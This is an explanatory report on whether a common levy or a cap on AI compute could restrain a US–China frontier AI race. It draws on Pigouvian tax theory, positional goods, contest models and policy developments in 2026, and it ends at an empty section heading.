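# Security rivalry and the choice between levies and caps in an international AI race

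## Carbon, arms and AI: the background to the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A government that thinks frontier AI is advancing dangerously fast has two main ways to slow it through compute. It can charge developers for each unit they use, or limit how many units they may use. If one country does either alone, much of the work may move abroad, so the harder question is what several governments, above all the United States and China, could do together.

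Climate policy offers a precedent for a common levy on AI. Many economists would prefer to cut carbon dioxide emissions by charging every emitter everywhere the same price. Suppose one power plant can cut a tonne of emissions for $20 and another only for $80, and both must pay $50 for each tonne they emit. The first plant cuts its emissions and the second pays the levy, so the cut happens where it is cheaper, and no official needs to know either plant's costs. This reasoning does not seem specific to carbon, which raises the question of why a common levy on AI might fail.

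States may want a different kind of benefit from AI than from coal. A tonne of coal gives a country the same electricity however much coal its neighbours burn, but the benefit of a frontier model may depend a good deal on how strong a rival's model is.

### Externalities, levies and caps

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's activity creates for others without payment. For example, a household that burns damp wood saves on fuel but exposes its neighbours to smoke. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the standard remedy to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a tax could make people take such costs into account. Ideally the tax equals the harm that one more unit does to everyone else. If each damp log does 50 cents of harm and is taxed 50 cents, the household burns it only when the warmth is worth at least 50 cents more to it than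 the log's untaxed price.

A levy, or price instrument, is a fixed charge on each unit that lets the quantity vary. A shop that charges ten cents for a plastic bag knows what a bag will cost the customer, but not how many bags it will hand out. A cap, or quantity instrument, fixes the quantity and lets the price vary. A lake owner who allows anglers 500 trout a season knows how many fish they will catch, but not what the last angler would have paid for one more.

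Governments don't know exactly how developers respond to price, so a wrong guess leads to more or less compute than they wanted under a levy, and to a higher or lower cost than they expected under a cap. If they did know, they could set a levy to produce any quantity they wanted, and the choice between the two instruments would matter much less.

Faivre and Cen address the worry that firms may treat a levy as a fee and carry on for as long as paying remains profitable. They also see this as a strength, because some activities should be priced rather than banned. They include catastrophic risk among the harms they examine, and suggest that where the harm lies in production itself, such as the training of a large model, a tax on inputs may work better than a tax on use. But the designs they work through concern water, electricity, creative work and lost payroll taxes, where the taxpayer is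 a firm with costs to recover. A government racing another government may not weigh costs in the same way.

### Free riders and security dilemmas

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the usual large-scale example. Public goods are prone to free-riding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tonne of carbon does $100 of damage worldwide, a tenth of it in the country that emits it, and that avoiding the tonne would cost that country $40. The world as a whole would gain $60 from the cut, but the country would spend $40 to save itself $10, so it waits for others to act. In general, a country that bears a share *s* of the worldwide damage *D* cuts on its own only when the cost is below *sD*, though the cut is worth making for the world whenever the cost is below *D*. A common carbon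 price of $100 per tonne closes that gap if every country keeps to it, but each would prefer to leave that to the others.

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is a different trap. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, even if neither intends to attack. The rival arms in response, and the first state ends up poorer and no safer.

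For treaties, the difference that matters between carbon and arms is the direction of the spillover. A country benefits when others cut carbon and is harmed when they build arms, so it wants more effort from them on the first and less on the second. A country that leaves a carbon agreement saves some money and makes the climate slightly worse for everyone. One that leaves an AI agreement might overtake the countries that stayed, a risk they have to consider before signing.

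Frontier AI probably has both problems. If a developer loses control of a dangerous model, the damage will spread beyond its own country. The risk to everyone else is a hazard externality, much like that of carbon emissions. Countries are also competing for a lead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported analysts making both points about the United States and China in September, describing a shared risk with competition looming. How far the carbon lesson applies to AI depends on which problem matters more to the governments involved, and the answer could differ between Washington and Beijing.

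### What makes a good positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976 for something whose value to its owner depends heavily on how much others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the Cornell economist Robert Frank illustrates the idea with two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the 3,000-square-foot house. The second is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Here most people take the four weeks. So housing is positional and holidays are much less so, though Frank says the difference is one of degree.

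Frank's model for what follows is an arms race. Two rival nations divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than the rival may be unpleasant, but being less well armed could end a nation's political independence. Each therefore shifts money into weapons and the other matches it, so both give up consumption without becoming more secure. The loss that one side's gain in standing imposes on the other is a positional externality, and Frank thinks taxes can correct it as they correct pollution.

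In the model, nations race only because they care more about rank in weapons than about rank in consumption. If they cared equally about both, Frank points out, the attraction of having more arms than the rival would exactly offset the pain of consuming less, and there would be no race. The model therefore applies to an AI race only if states care more about being ahead in AI than about being ahead in whatever they give up for it.

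AI is not purely positional either. A model that finds a new drug or speeds up office work is useful to a country whatever its rival has. The positional part is the military and strategic lead, and perhaps some of the commercial lead.

It is easy, at this point, to run three claims together:

- The value of frontier AI is relative. What a state gains depends on how far ahead of its rival it is.
- The value is very large. The security stake, meaning what a state would pay to win the race or to avoid losing it, might be a sizeable part of national income.
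- Demand hardly responds to price. If compute cost twice as much, the state would buy nearly as much of it.

Relative value, high value and price-insensitive demand are separate properties, and none implies the others. Two soft-drink companies may advertise mainly to cancel out each other's advertising, so that the value is relative, and still both buy less airtime when its price goes up. Water is worth an enormous amount to a household, which will still stop watering the lawn if the bill doubles. Demand for table salt barely changes with price because salt is such a small part of the budget. The water example shows why "states want this badly" doesn't imply "states won't react to a levy". How much a state would pay for the whole prize differs from how much it cuts back when each further chip costs more. Frank's arms race explains why both sides spend too much on weapons, but not what either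 would do if the price of weapons doubled.

People disagree about AI levies largely because they disagree about which of the three claims holds. If value is relative, a charge on both sides might leave each in the same place in the race, which is the optimistic argument for a levy. If demand barely responds to price, a levy raises money but slows nothing, and a cap begins to look better. If the stake is huge, so is the reward for secretly breaking a limit, which is a problem for caps. Some people conclude from the size of the stake that neither instrument will hold until the stake shrinks.

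### Why compute is the thing to tax or cap

Governments can't easily tax "dangerous AI" directly because there is no agreed unit for it, but they can count chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. People can copy an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost and share it without losing it. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it.

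They add that large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre and draws a great deal of power. They also say that officials can measure and report computing power in standard units. The supply chain is very narrow, too. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore apply a levy or a cap at a few points, and could use the number of chips sold as a rough check on what developers declare. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a physical cap, which would limit how chips can connect to one another.

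Compute is only a proxy for capability. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware weaken any control based on compute, that some narrow models may be dangerous despite using little compute, and that controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. If a developer learns to get the same model out of half the chips, it pays half as much under a levy per chip, and a fixed cap on chips allows twice as many such models.

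Governments already ration compute, though not to slow everyone down. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. These restrictions are a quantity limit that one rival imposes on another to protect its lead. They suggest that governments can administer limits on compute, but provide little evidence about whether two rivals would accept a limit on themselves.

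### Where policy stands in December 2026

No international levy or cap on compute exists. The nearest thing to a settlement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), which President Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits the companies' speed or their use of compute. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found only a vague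 reference in it to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed the accord and called it "a start".

On the same day, Trump rejected the idea of working with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he thought cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese counterparts. His position had not changed much by November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at talks in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

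The refusal is not total, however. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed, days before the accord, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue is meant to share testing methods and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Bessent said after Shenzhen that both presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The most useful point for this report is probably that both governments have so far found common ground where it slows neither of them down.

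Taxes on AI drew much attention in 2026, but mainly as a domestic issue. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, collects local, state and federal options in the United States, including taxes on computer equipment and tariffs or export fees on AI chips. His reasons are to raise public revenue and to address the costs that data centres put on their neighbours, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power. Virginia approved what Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls the first statewide tax tied to data centres' electricity use.

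The bills in Congress have similar aims. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes one from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres above one megawatt a cent per kilowatt-hour, and another from Representative Greg Casar that would tax tokens, the small units of data that models process, at a rate linked to unemployment. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would put an excise tax on data-centre operators to fund help for workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Ramzanali puts the federal tax breaks that five large technology companies received in 2025 at $75 billion, more than forty times as much. The two figures cover different sets of companies, but a tax that small is plainly not meant to stop anyone building.

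Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on model use to address AI's economic risks. They contrast this with the attention safety researchers have given to the risks from what models can do.

Slowing AI comes up in the debate mostly as a side benefit or an objection. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and that a tax that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. They mean this as a warning to people who want revenue. For a government that wants restraint, the purpose is to reduce training, and a levy that brings in a great deal of money year after year would be a disappointment.

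A more awkward objection comes from the think tank ITIF, whose *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that an American compute tax would send investment abroad, weaken the country's lead and hardly reduce the global pace. Against a tax in one country, this seems to me mostly right but overstated, since some data centres would stay where their customers and power supplies are. A common levy is the natural reply, but it works only if the countries charging it include the rival that Washington fears will take the lead.

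## The case that a levy cannot restrain a determined rival

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a common levy on compute and both charged it honestly. A company would cancel a new data centre that the levy made unprofitable, but a government that feared defeat without one might pay the levy and build it anyway. People who doubt that a price can slow an AI race usually have such a government in mind, but a large security stake does not by itself prove them right. To show that a state would hardly cut back, they must also consider what the state is buying, who ends up with the levy revenue, what the levy charges for, and how long the higher price lasts.

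### A programme of fixed size

A levy normally works by discouraging a buyer from the last few units, the ones it is unsure about. A state in a race may have no such units. Suppose it believes that a rival will dominate it unless it completes a programme of a certain size, and that a smaller one would be worthless. It then chooses between building the whole programme and building nothing. If the programme costs *C* before the levy and the levy rate is *t*, the state builds as long as *C*(1 + *t*) is less than its security stake *V*, or equivalently, as long as *t* is below *V*/*C* − 1.

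Suppose the programme costs $100 billion and *V* is $1 trillion. A levy of 50 percent raises the bill to $150 billion and a levy of 400 percent raises it to $500 billion, but the state buys the same chips in both cases. The bill reaches $1 trillion only at 900 percent. The state builds the whole programme at any rate below that and cancels it at any rate above, so no rate makes it build a smaller programme.

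Officials setting the levy would have to guess where this cliff is. It would be at 1,900 percent if the stake were $2 trillion, but at 300 percent if the stake were $1 trillion and the programme cost $250 billion. Governments have little reason to tell a rival the size of the stake or the cost of the programme.

The problem is worse when the two states have different stakes. If the rival needs the same $100 billion programme but would pay only $300 billion for it, its limit is a levy of 200 percent. A levy between 200 and 900 percent would stop the rival but not the first state, so the rival would never agree to it. The only other options are rates below 200 percent, which would stop neither state, and rates above 900 percent, which would amount to a ban.

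Meanwhile the levy would affect everyone else. A firm running customer-service chatbots at a thin margin might cut back under a 50 percent levy. In the short run chip factories would keep producing about as much as before, so the pre-levy price of chips would probably fall, and the state's programme would cost slightly less than planned. Over several years the world might end up with noticeably fewer chips, while the most worrying programme was among the few that had not slowed down.

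A state can also end up paying the levy to itself. If a share *s* of the revenue returns to the payer, a levy of *t* raises the payer's real costs by only *t*(1 − *s*). At *s* = 1, the treasury bills the defence ministry, or bills a company and refunds it through a contract, and the government as a whole is no poorer. If two governments paid into a common fund and split it equally, each would get back half of whatever it put in. With *s* = 1/2, a 100 percent levy would raise real costs by only 50 percent, and the $100 billion programme would still be worth running at any rate up to 1,800 percent. A fund that returned nothing to either side would keep *s* at zero, but both governments would then have to hand over money, during a race, to a body that neither controls.

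### What a charge for harm leaves out

Pigou's rule would set the levy equal to the harm done to others. Faivre and Cen warn that a vague definition of the taxed activity could tax harmless work or miss harmful work. If officials solved that problem and measured the harm perfectly, each developer would pay for the danger it creates for others, which would correct the hazard externality. But developers also hurry to get ahead, and a charge for danger does not change the reward for getting ahead.

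Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two motives in a model of three competing AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that runs from an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. A lab that finishes this period earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Moving faster also leaves less time to build up safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

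In the main version, racing labs put half their compute into capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. At that pace, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added up) by 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month in Gan's units. The labs refuse the extra month all the same, so arriving a month earlier must be worth that much to them. Gan splits the 8.3 percent into three parts:

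- Discounting supplies 0.25, because a reward is worth slightly more the sooner it comes.
- The hazard externality supplies 0.50. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it wants three times as large a cut in danger before it agrees to wait.
- The contest has to supply the remaining 7.5. A month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize at its rivals' expense.

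Discounting and the hazard externality therefore explain only 0.75 of the 8.3. A rule that set one research share for all three labs would remove the hazard externality and the contest. Labs acting jointly would accept any month of delay that saved more than 0.25.

Gan then takes the motives away one at a time and lets the labs choose again:

| What remains in the model | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
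|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing and the common rule are 69 percentage points apart, and the share of that gap due to the contest depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, over 90 percent of the gap, which taken alone would be strong evidence against any levy that prices only harm. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it causes gives every private reward, including the prize, three times the weight. The contest is therefore worth 7.5 percent a month to that lab, compared with 2.5 percent to a lab that counts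 all of the danger.

A levy equal to the harm corresponds most closely to the "contest only" row, where the labs still compete but each pays for all the danger it adds. Research falls from 50 to 3.1 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. So the model supports the sceptics less than the 90 percent figure suggests. The levy would leave the risk more than five times as high as a common rule would, but less than half as high as in an open race.

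Gan did not measure the strength of the contest, either. The model assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for whatever part of that spending the other motives don't explain. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan offers it as an illustration. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second and 44 percent on average. By those figures, a charge for harm would lower the risk from 25 percent to about 8 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common rule.

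The players are also firms chasing a commercial prize. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats rival states separately, as governments that decide whether to keep a monitored pause. Neither paper includes a levy, so any lesson for levies on states is an inference.

A government may care far more about a year's lead than a company does, and Gan's formula gives some idea of how much more it would have to care to offset a levy. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest would have to be about 3.2 times as strong before labs that paid for all their harm went back to spending half their compute on research. At that strength, a one-year head start would multiply the odds by about 18. Officials who think the first country to reach a certain level of AI will dominate all others might find that figure reasonable. Officials who expect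 the follower to copy the leader within months would not, and a levy should restrain them considerably.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which two developers each decide whether to move first. The first mover pays the cost of development and takes most of the prize, and the second mover takes the rest. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same damage, so the shared danger does not affect the decision at all.

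Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is $100 billion, of which the second mover gets a fifth. Development costs the first mover $10 billion. The AI has an even chance of being safe, and a failure does $100 billion of damage to each side. The first mover can then expect $40 billion from the prize, less $50 billion of damage and $10 billion of costs, a loss of $20 billion. The second mover can expect $10 billion less $50 billion, a loss of $40 billion. Both would do better if nobody moved, but moving first beats coming second by $20 billion. The $50 billion of expected damage is in both sums, so it cancels, and it would also cancel if it were $500 billion. Developers race at an expected loss over a range of prizes that Tan calls the Suicide Region.

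A levy can still work in this game if it falls on the first mover. In the example, any charge above $20 billion makes second place the better option, so a charge equal to the rival's expected damage, $50 billion, is more than enough. But if the prize is $300 billion, moving first is worth $80 billion more than coming second, and a state would pay the $50 billion and race. A levy equal to the harm stops the race only where the harm to the rival exceeds the gain from being first instead of second. People who think a levy suits a race for position have a different proposal in mind, a larger levy that also charges for the rival's lost position.

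Kapelko worries that a levy could not be collected from unwilling developers, since no world government exists to impose it, and proposes a voluntary fee instead. An intermediary would arrange deals in which labs share compute or data, charge them for the extra danger that the resulting speed-up creates, and spend the money on alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Labs would accept the fee because the deals are worth more to them than it costs. The fee would not lead any lab to slow down. It would make the race less deadly only by funding safety research, and Kapelko finds that even this fails if too much of the research also makes models more capable.

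### A price that does not stay high

Falling costs also work against a levy. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

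When costs fall that fast, a levy only delays a rival. If costs fall by a factor *g* each year, a levy of *t* means that a given budget can afford a given score log(1 + *t*)/log *g* years later. With *g* = 13, a levy that doubles the price causes a delay of 0.27 years, a little over three months. Even the 900 percent levy from the threshold example would cause a delay of less than eleven months. To hold the price of a score at its starting level, officials would have to raise the levy to 1,200 percent after one year and to 16,800 percent after two.

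The rate of decline varies a good deal, and so does the delay. Roodman and Bye find that costs drop fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year. A levy that doubled the price would then gain a delay of less than two months. Two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year, and the same levy would gain more than five months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems, which imply delays of about two and a half and seven months. All of these delays are short compared with the years a treaty would probably take to negotiate.

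The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model to reach an old score, though, not the cost of training a new model that beats every other. Training costs are rising steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

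The falling-cost objection is weaker than the three-month figure suggests if the aim is to slow the race at the front. Falling costs are a problem for a government that wants to keep some dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of everyone's reach, because the ability gets cheaper every month whatever the levy. But a government in a race gains little from matching last year's model at a thirteenth of the price. It wants to put as much compute as it can behind the next model, and a percentage levy adds to the cost of that compute for as long as the levy lasts.

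The difference between a chip and what a developer gets out of it does carry over to the frontier. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute, so most of the gain came from something other than cheaper chips. A levy per unit of compute does not tax better algorithms, and even gives developers more reason to find them. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity, measured in the ordinary way, grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted compute in the ordinary way would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

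When GPT-4 was still new, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made a related objection to a proposal for a small tax on each call to a language model. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, he argued that because compute was getting cheaper so quickly, a tax would delay AI development only briefly unless it made up most of the cost of use. He added that a fixed charge per call would push developers towards the most powerful model they could train, since a stronger model provides more value per taxed call. He also doubted that China would accept a prohibitive tax if it was unwilling to slow down under any circumstances.

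These objections apply to some levies much more than others. Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with their size, and thought it much easier to enforce than a tax on use. His doubt about China is whether a determined state would join, but a state that refuses to slow down would also refuse a cap. His argument about timing seems harder to answer. Tax authorities collect after the fact and pursue evaders over years. If a secret training run matters within months, a penalty for unpaid tax may come after the race is over.

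### Taxing the winnings

Taxing a contest may not reduce the effort contestants put into it. Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, study firms that spend money to win a prize, for example by lobbying for a licence. The prize goes either to the highest bidder or to the winner of a lottery in which each firm's chance equals its share of total spending. They consider a tax on the firms' realised profits and a tax on their spending, and find conditions under which taxes raise revenue without reducing the firms' effort or profits.

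A tax on profits can leave a contestant's effort unchanged. Suppose a contestant chooses its spending *x* to maximize the expected prize minus *x*. If the government taxes the result at 40 percent, with spending deductible and losses refunded, it takes 40 percent of the prize and covers 40 percent of the spending. The contestant keeps 60 percent of the same quantity, so whatever *x* was best before the tax is still best after it.

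Several popular proposals tax the gains from AI, including taxes on AI companies' profits and windfall taxes on whoever wins. These may be good ways to raise revenue, but they do little to slow spending on compute if companies can deduct it. They would restrain a state even less, since nobody can tax the security it expects to gain. Only a charge on effort, such as a levy on compute, has much hope of restraining a state. The standard contest model, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort, predicts that such a charge reduces the effort each side buys. Anyone who says a levy on compute would fail has to explain why a state would behave differently from the contestants in that model.

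### How fixed is demand?

The usual explanation is the threshold project, which depends on the state having no use for a slightly smaller programme. Suppose the programme still costs $100 billion and the stake is still $1 trillion, but the first $60 billion secures rough parity with the rival, worth $900 billion, and the last $40 billion adds a margin of safety worth $100 billion. A levy above 150 percent raises the cost of the last part to more than $100 billion, so the state drops it. The programme shrinks by 40 percent at a sixth of the levy rate required in the first version of the example. The state wants victory as badly as before, but the last part of the programme is worth less per dollar than the first.

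Real AI programmes look more like this second version, at least from the outside. A government can order fewer chips, build one data centre instead of two, train a somewhat smaller model or start six months later. Each of these is a disadvantage in a race, but few would plainly decide who wins. A defender of the threshold view can reply that governments do not know where the threshold lies, and that a frightened government will treat every chip as the one that might matter. That may be true, but it is a claim about how frightened officials behave, and the size of *V* does not show whether it is true.

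The sceptics' case requires a state's demand for compute to have an elasticity close to 0.1, where elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity of 0.1, doubling the price would cut the state's purchases by 7 percent, and even a tenfold price would cut them by only about a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the price would cut purchases by 29 percent.

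No state has yet faced an international levy on its AI compute, so past behaviour cannot show how much a levy would reduce demand. The effect probably depends largely on how governments plan. If a defence ministry decides how much compute it needs and the treasury pays whatever that costs, demand is nearly fixed and the sceptics are right. If the treasury instead sets a budget for compute, doubling the price halves the number of chips the ministry can buy.

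## The case that a levy suits a race for position

Optimists about a levy agree with sceptics that states want frontier AI largely for the lead it gives over a rival, but they think this makes a levy suitable. If a levy made both sides buy less, each could keep its place in the race and save money, and the dangerous work would slow down.

### From interview suits to chips

Robert Frank uses examples from ordinary spending to argue for taxing positional races. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) describes some job applicants who start wearing expensive suits. The others then make a worse impression unless they spend more too. Once everyone has bought a better suit, each applicant has the same chance of getting the job as before, but less money. They might all welcome a spending limit, but they have no practical way to negotiate one.

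The harm in such races can be physical. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, describes a family choosing a 2,500-pound Honda Civic on roads shared with vehicles of 6,000 pounds or more. A driver is roughly five times as likely to die in a collision when the other vehicle is that heavy. Someone who buys a heavier car becomes safer but puts everyone in a lighter one at greater risk, and a state that arms does something similar to other states.

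Frank would tax such spending as governments tax pollution. He recommends a tax because it is flexible, as a carbon price is for power plants with different costs. This works because the damage depends mostly on the total and much less on who causes it.

That condition fails when the only two parties are rivals. Fish downstream do equally well whichever factory cuts its waste, but China gains far more from an American cut in compute than from a Chinese one. A tax on both countries therefore has to slow them together.

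Frank's taxes also require a government that can collect from everyone in the race. According to *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), an outline of the 2008 article, the remedy for military races is an arms control agreement, which works like an enforceable contract. Frank's argument therefore supports mutual restraint between states, but it does not establish whether a levy can achieve it.

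### What rivalry does to demand

The sceptics' case needs a state's demand for compute to barely respond to price, and it is tempting to think that rivalry makes it so. A simple formula shows why it need not. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write a state's security as

*U* = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability

where *ψ* (psi) is a rivalry coefficient. At *ψ* = 0 the state doesn't care what its rival has, and at *ψ* = 1 it cares only about the gap. Suppose it has 10 points of capability and its rival has 8. With *ψ* at 0.5 its security is 6, and one more point of its own raises that to 7. With *ψ* at 1 its security is only 2, and one more point raises it to 3. The extra point is worth the same in both cases.

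A state that weighs cost against benefit buys compute until the next chip is no longer worth its price. Since *ψ* doesn't affect what the next chip is worth, it doesn't affect how the state responds to a levy. For example, if every doubling of compute added the same amount of capability, doubling the price would halve the state's purchases at any value of *ψ*.

In this model, a more positional race justifies a higher levy but does not change how responsive demand is. When one state gains a dollar's worth of capability, the other loses *ψ* dollars, so the pair gains only 1 − *ψ* dollars. Without a levy, each state buys compute until the last dollar spent brings it a dollar of benefit, so the pair overspends. For two identical states, the levy that corrects this is *t* = *ψ*/(1 − *ψ*), which is 25 percent when *ψ* is 0.2, 100 percent when *ψ* is 0.5 and 400 percent when *ψ* is 0.8. At *ψ* =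 1 no finite levy is high enough, because extra compute gives the pair no net benefit.

Catalini and colleagues use the formula to reach a gloomier conclusion. They treat the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state that slows down to make its AI safer loses ground to one that does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. They attribute this to *ψ* being above zero. But a state that pauses gives up capability even if *ψ* is zero. The rivalry term adds the harm each state suffers because the other keeps going. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that one state will slow down alone, and supporters of a common levy would agree.

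The formula is also linear, which may be its main weakness. Under it, the tenth point of capability is worth the same whether the rival has 8 points or 80. A state that fears defeat might value a chip far more when the race is close. A formula that allows for this has to make a chip's value depend on the rival's capability, as a contest model does.

### Two states, one levy

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys a family of models that economists have applied to elections, lawsuits, lobbying and wars. In the simplest, each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. Suppose two states value victory at *V*, buy *x*₁ and *x*₂ units of compute at a cost of *c* each, and pay a levy at rate *t*. The first state's expected payoff is

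*V* × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*(1 + *t*)*x*₁

One more unit raises the state's chance of winning by *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)². The state keeps buying until *V* times that figure has fallen to the price of a unit, *c*(1 + *t*). The second state does the same, so if their stakes are equal they buy the same amount, *x*. The condition then becomes *V*/(4*x*) = *c*(1 + *t*), which gives

*x* = *V*/(4*c*(1 + *t*))

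Suppose two states compete for a stake worth $1 trillion, and a chip costs $25,000, including its share of the building and power supply. Without a levy, each state buys 10 million chips for $250 billion. With a 100 percent levy, each buys 5 million chips and still pays $250 billion, half of which is the levy. Each has an even chance of winning in both cases.

Total spending, including the levy, stays at *V*/4 whatever the rate, so the states behave as if they had fixed budgets for compute. In equilibrium the elasticity of demand is 1, ten times the figure of about 0.1 that the sceptics' argument requires. Each state can cut back this much because its rival is also cutting back, so it needs fewer chips to keep pace.

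Adding contestants doesn't change the proportion by which a levy cuts compute. By Corchón's general formula, three states with the same stake would each buy 2*V*/9*c*, and combined spending would rise from $500 billion to $667 billion. A 100 percent levy would still halve their compute.

Rivals with different stakes also keep their relative positions under a levy. With stakes of *V*₁ and *V*₂, the ratio of their compute is *V*₁/*V*₂ whatever the size of the levy. The table shows an example in which one state would pay $1 trillion to win and the other would pay $300 billion.

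| Levy | Price per chip | Chips, $1 trillion stake | Chips, $300 billion stake | First state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | 7.1 million | 2.1 million | 77% |
| 100% | $50,000 | 3.6 million | 1.1 million | 77% |
| 400% | $125,000 | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 77% |

No levy rate stops only the weaker state, as some would if each were buying an all-or-nothing programme.

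The result holds for more than the simplest contest. Corchón's proof for two contestants requires only that their chances stay the same when both multiply their effort by the same factor. It also shows that the ratio of their efforts depends on the price each side pays. If two states have equal stakes but one pays $50,000 for a chip that costs the other $25,000, perhaps because of export controls, the second buys twice as many. A percentage levy preserves that ratio. A flat charge of $50,000 per chip would raise the prices to $100,000 and $75,000, narrowing the ratio to four to three. The leader should therefore prefer a percentage levy and the follower a flat charge.

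Some races may depend on the size of the gap instead of the ratio. If a lead of 5 million chips is what frightens a rival, halving both sides' compute also halves the lead, so the leader loses some of its advantage. In Gan's model, the outcome depends on how many months apart the competitors finish, and halving slightly favours the leader. If one lab puts half its compute into research and its rival a quarter, they finish 4.1 months apart under Gan's formula for finishing dates. If both halve their research compute, the gap grows to 4.5 months, and the leader's odds improve from about 1.36 to 1 to about 1.40 to 1.

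### One price or a ratio of caps

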